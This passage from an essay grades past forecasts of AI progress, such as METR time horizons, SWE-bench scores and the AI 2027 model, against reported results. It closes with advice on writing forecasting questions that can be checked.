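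Forecasts of the growth rate have done better. In March, the median forecast on Manifold was a doubling time of about 3.9 months, close to the 3.6 months reported in November, though the final figure under the market's rules may differ.

Cotra also forecast a top score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has no maximum. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Cotra's forecast was therefore 3 points too high if no later model has improved on GPT-6 Astra.

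### Two grades for AI 2027

AI 2027 came with a model of how time horizons would grow. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the model's forecast of the 80% coding time horizon with actual progress. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from the model, but 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the project had originally published.

Both grades use the same actual horizons. The published graph contained an error, and its line rose about 1.6 times as fast as the trajectory the authors later used for comparison. They chose that trajectory from the middle of those in which AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, as it does in the story. They also adjusted the calculation for a later version of METR's tasks.

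The 0.66 is the fairer measure of the forecast readers saw in 2025. A commenter on tdo's post that August read the graph as showing an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes, and the commenter couldn't see how any model would reach four hours in time. No model did, and even at 50% success, the record horizon in mid-January was under five hours. The 1.04 is a better test of the model behind the graph, but a more lenient one, because the authors picked the trajectory after seeing some of the results.

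The corrected trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, which is probably too fast. METR's reported level in November was about one working week, presumably at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. The forecast was on pace after nine months but is likely to be too high by a factor of more than three after 21, because each doubling in it takes less time than the one before.

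### One horizon or several?

Other forecasts use the term "50% horizon" for different abilities. Redwood Research published a forecast that, by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This is compatible with METR's figure of a working week, because METR's tasks come with less precise instructions. But the Redwood forecast will be hard to grade unless somebody assembles and times tasks of the kind it describes.

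Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons for real work are much shorter. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research, Naam estimates that extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 and 41 times the companies' internal 80% horizons. This is a good reason not to read a horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI. It doesn't show that forecasts of METR's horizons were wrong, because those forecasts were about METR's tasks.

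A forecast of how long a task models can do without writing out their reasoning was far too low. *Think Fast* measured this time horizon on a mix of puzzles and other tasks. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model nearly saturated the test, but even the low end of the full range, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 forecast.

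### Are errors smaller when a measure has a maximum?

Forecast errors look smaller on SWE-bench partly because scores can't exceed 100%. A forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, while a forecast of a time horizon can be wrong by any factor. Converting the errors into time makes the two measures comparable.

| Forecast | Maximum? | Error on its own scale | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
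| SWE-bench Verified, 88% by the end of 2025 | Yes | 7 points too high | 14 weeks too early |
| SWE-bench Verified, 85% by the end of August 2025 | Yes | 10 points too high | 7 months too early |
| SWE-bench Verified, 54% for simple agents in January 2026 | Yes | 23 points too low | At least 6 months too late |
| 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 | No | 3.5 times too high | About 6 months too early |
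| 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | No | 40% too low so far | About 4 months too late |
| 50% horizon of one month by mid-2029 | No | | About 2 years too late, at the current pace |

The eight-hour forecast comes from Greenblatt, who had seen reasonable arguments for such fast progress but did not expect it. The four-month figure in the next row is based on the assumption that horizons grew steadily up to METR's November update.

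The short-term forecasts were off by about three to seven months, whether or not the measure had a maximum score. A maximum therefore mostly changes how large the errors look, and doesn't seem to make progress easier to predict.

SWE-bench Verified can also understate progress. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 2.5 times as long as Claude Opus 4.5's, but its Verified score was 0.1 points lower. Some of the gain in horizon may be measurement error, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. But Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled around every 135 days in the first part of 2025, faster than in 2024, while the best Verified score hardly moved. Part of the slow stretch on SWE-bench was probably due to the benchmark.

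Scores on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder test, have already levelled off near 80%, so the 86% that Manifold's traders expected in April also looks too high.

### Writing forecasts that can be checked

A forecasting question about a coding score should name the scaffold. CAIS found that GPT-5.4 mini solved 38.3% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks with a plain command line and 50.7% in OpenAI's own coding tool, while OpenAI reported 54.4%. A forecast of 50% could therefore be 12 points too high, nearly exact or 4 points too low, depending on which score is used. The scaffold's version, the time limit and internet access also matter.

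A fixed scaffold may suit one company's models better than another's and go out of date as models change. The best remedy is probably to forecast both the score in a fixed, simple scaffold and the best score by any permitted method. The statistical model from February 2025 forecast both, and a single forecast wouldn't have shown how far models' dependence on their scaffolds had fallen.

Forecasters should also agree in advance which results, and which version of them, will settle the question. METR's paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes, but tdo's post from August 2025 gives 92. AI 2027's grade depended on an adjustment for new tasks, and Cotra's 24-hour forecast couldn't have been settled reliably with the tasks METR was using in May. A good rule would name the publisher and the set of tasks, and say what happens if the publisher changes its method or stops reporting. For time horizons,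 it is safer to ask about the doubling time, as the 2026 AI Digest survey does, because errors in the human timings affect it less.

Asking about several measures helps distinguish a bad forecast of AI progress from a bad forecast of one benchmark. AI 2027 was far too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified in 2025 but roughly on pace for time horizons, according to its authors' corrected comparison. A general index isn't enough by itself because it can rank models differently from a coding index. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra leads the overall Epoch index, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads the software engineering version by 167 to 164.

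At least one measure should involve work that a computer can't easily grade. For one task in METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster who looked only at automatically graded tasks would have had no warning of that result.

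Finally, forecasters should predict dates as well as scores, preferably for more than one score level. If the AI Digest survey had also asked when models would reach 80%, 85% and 90%, anyone could have checked by autumn 2025 whether progress was behind respondents' expectations, and by how many months.
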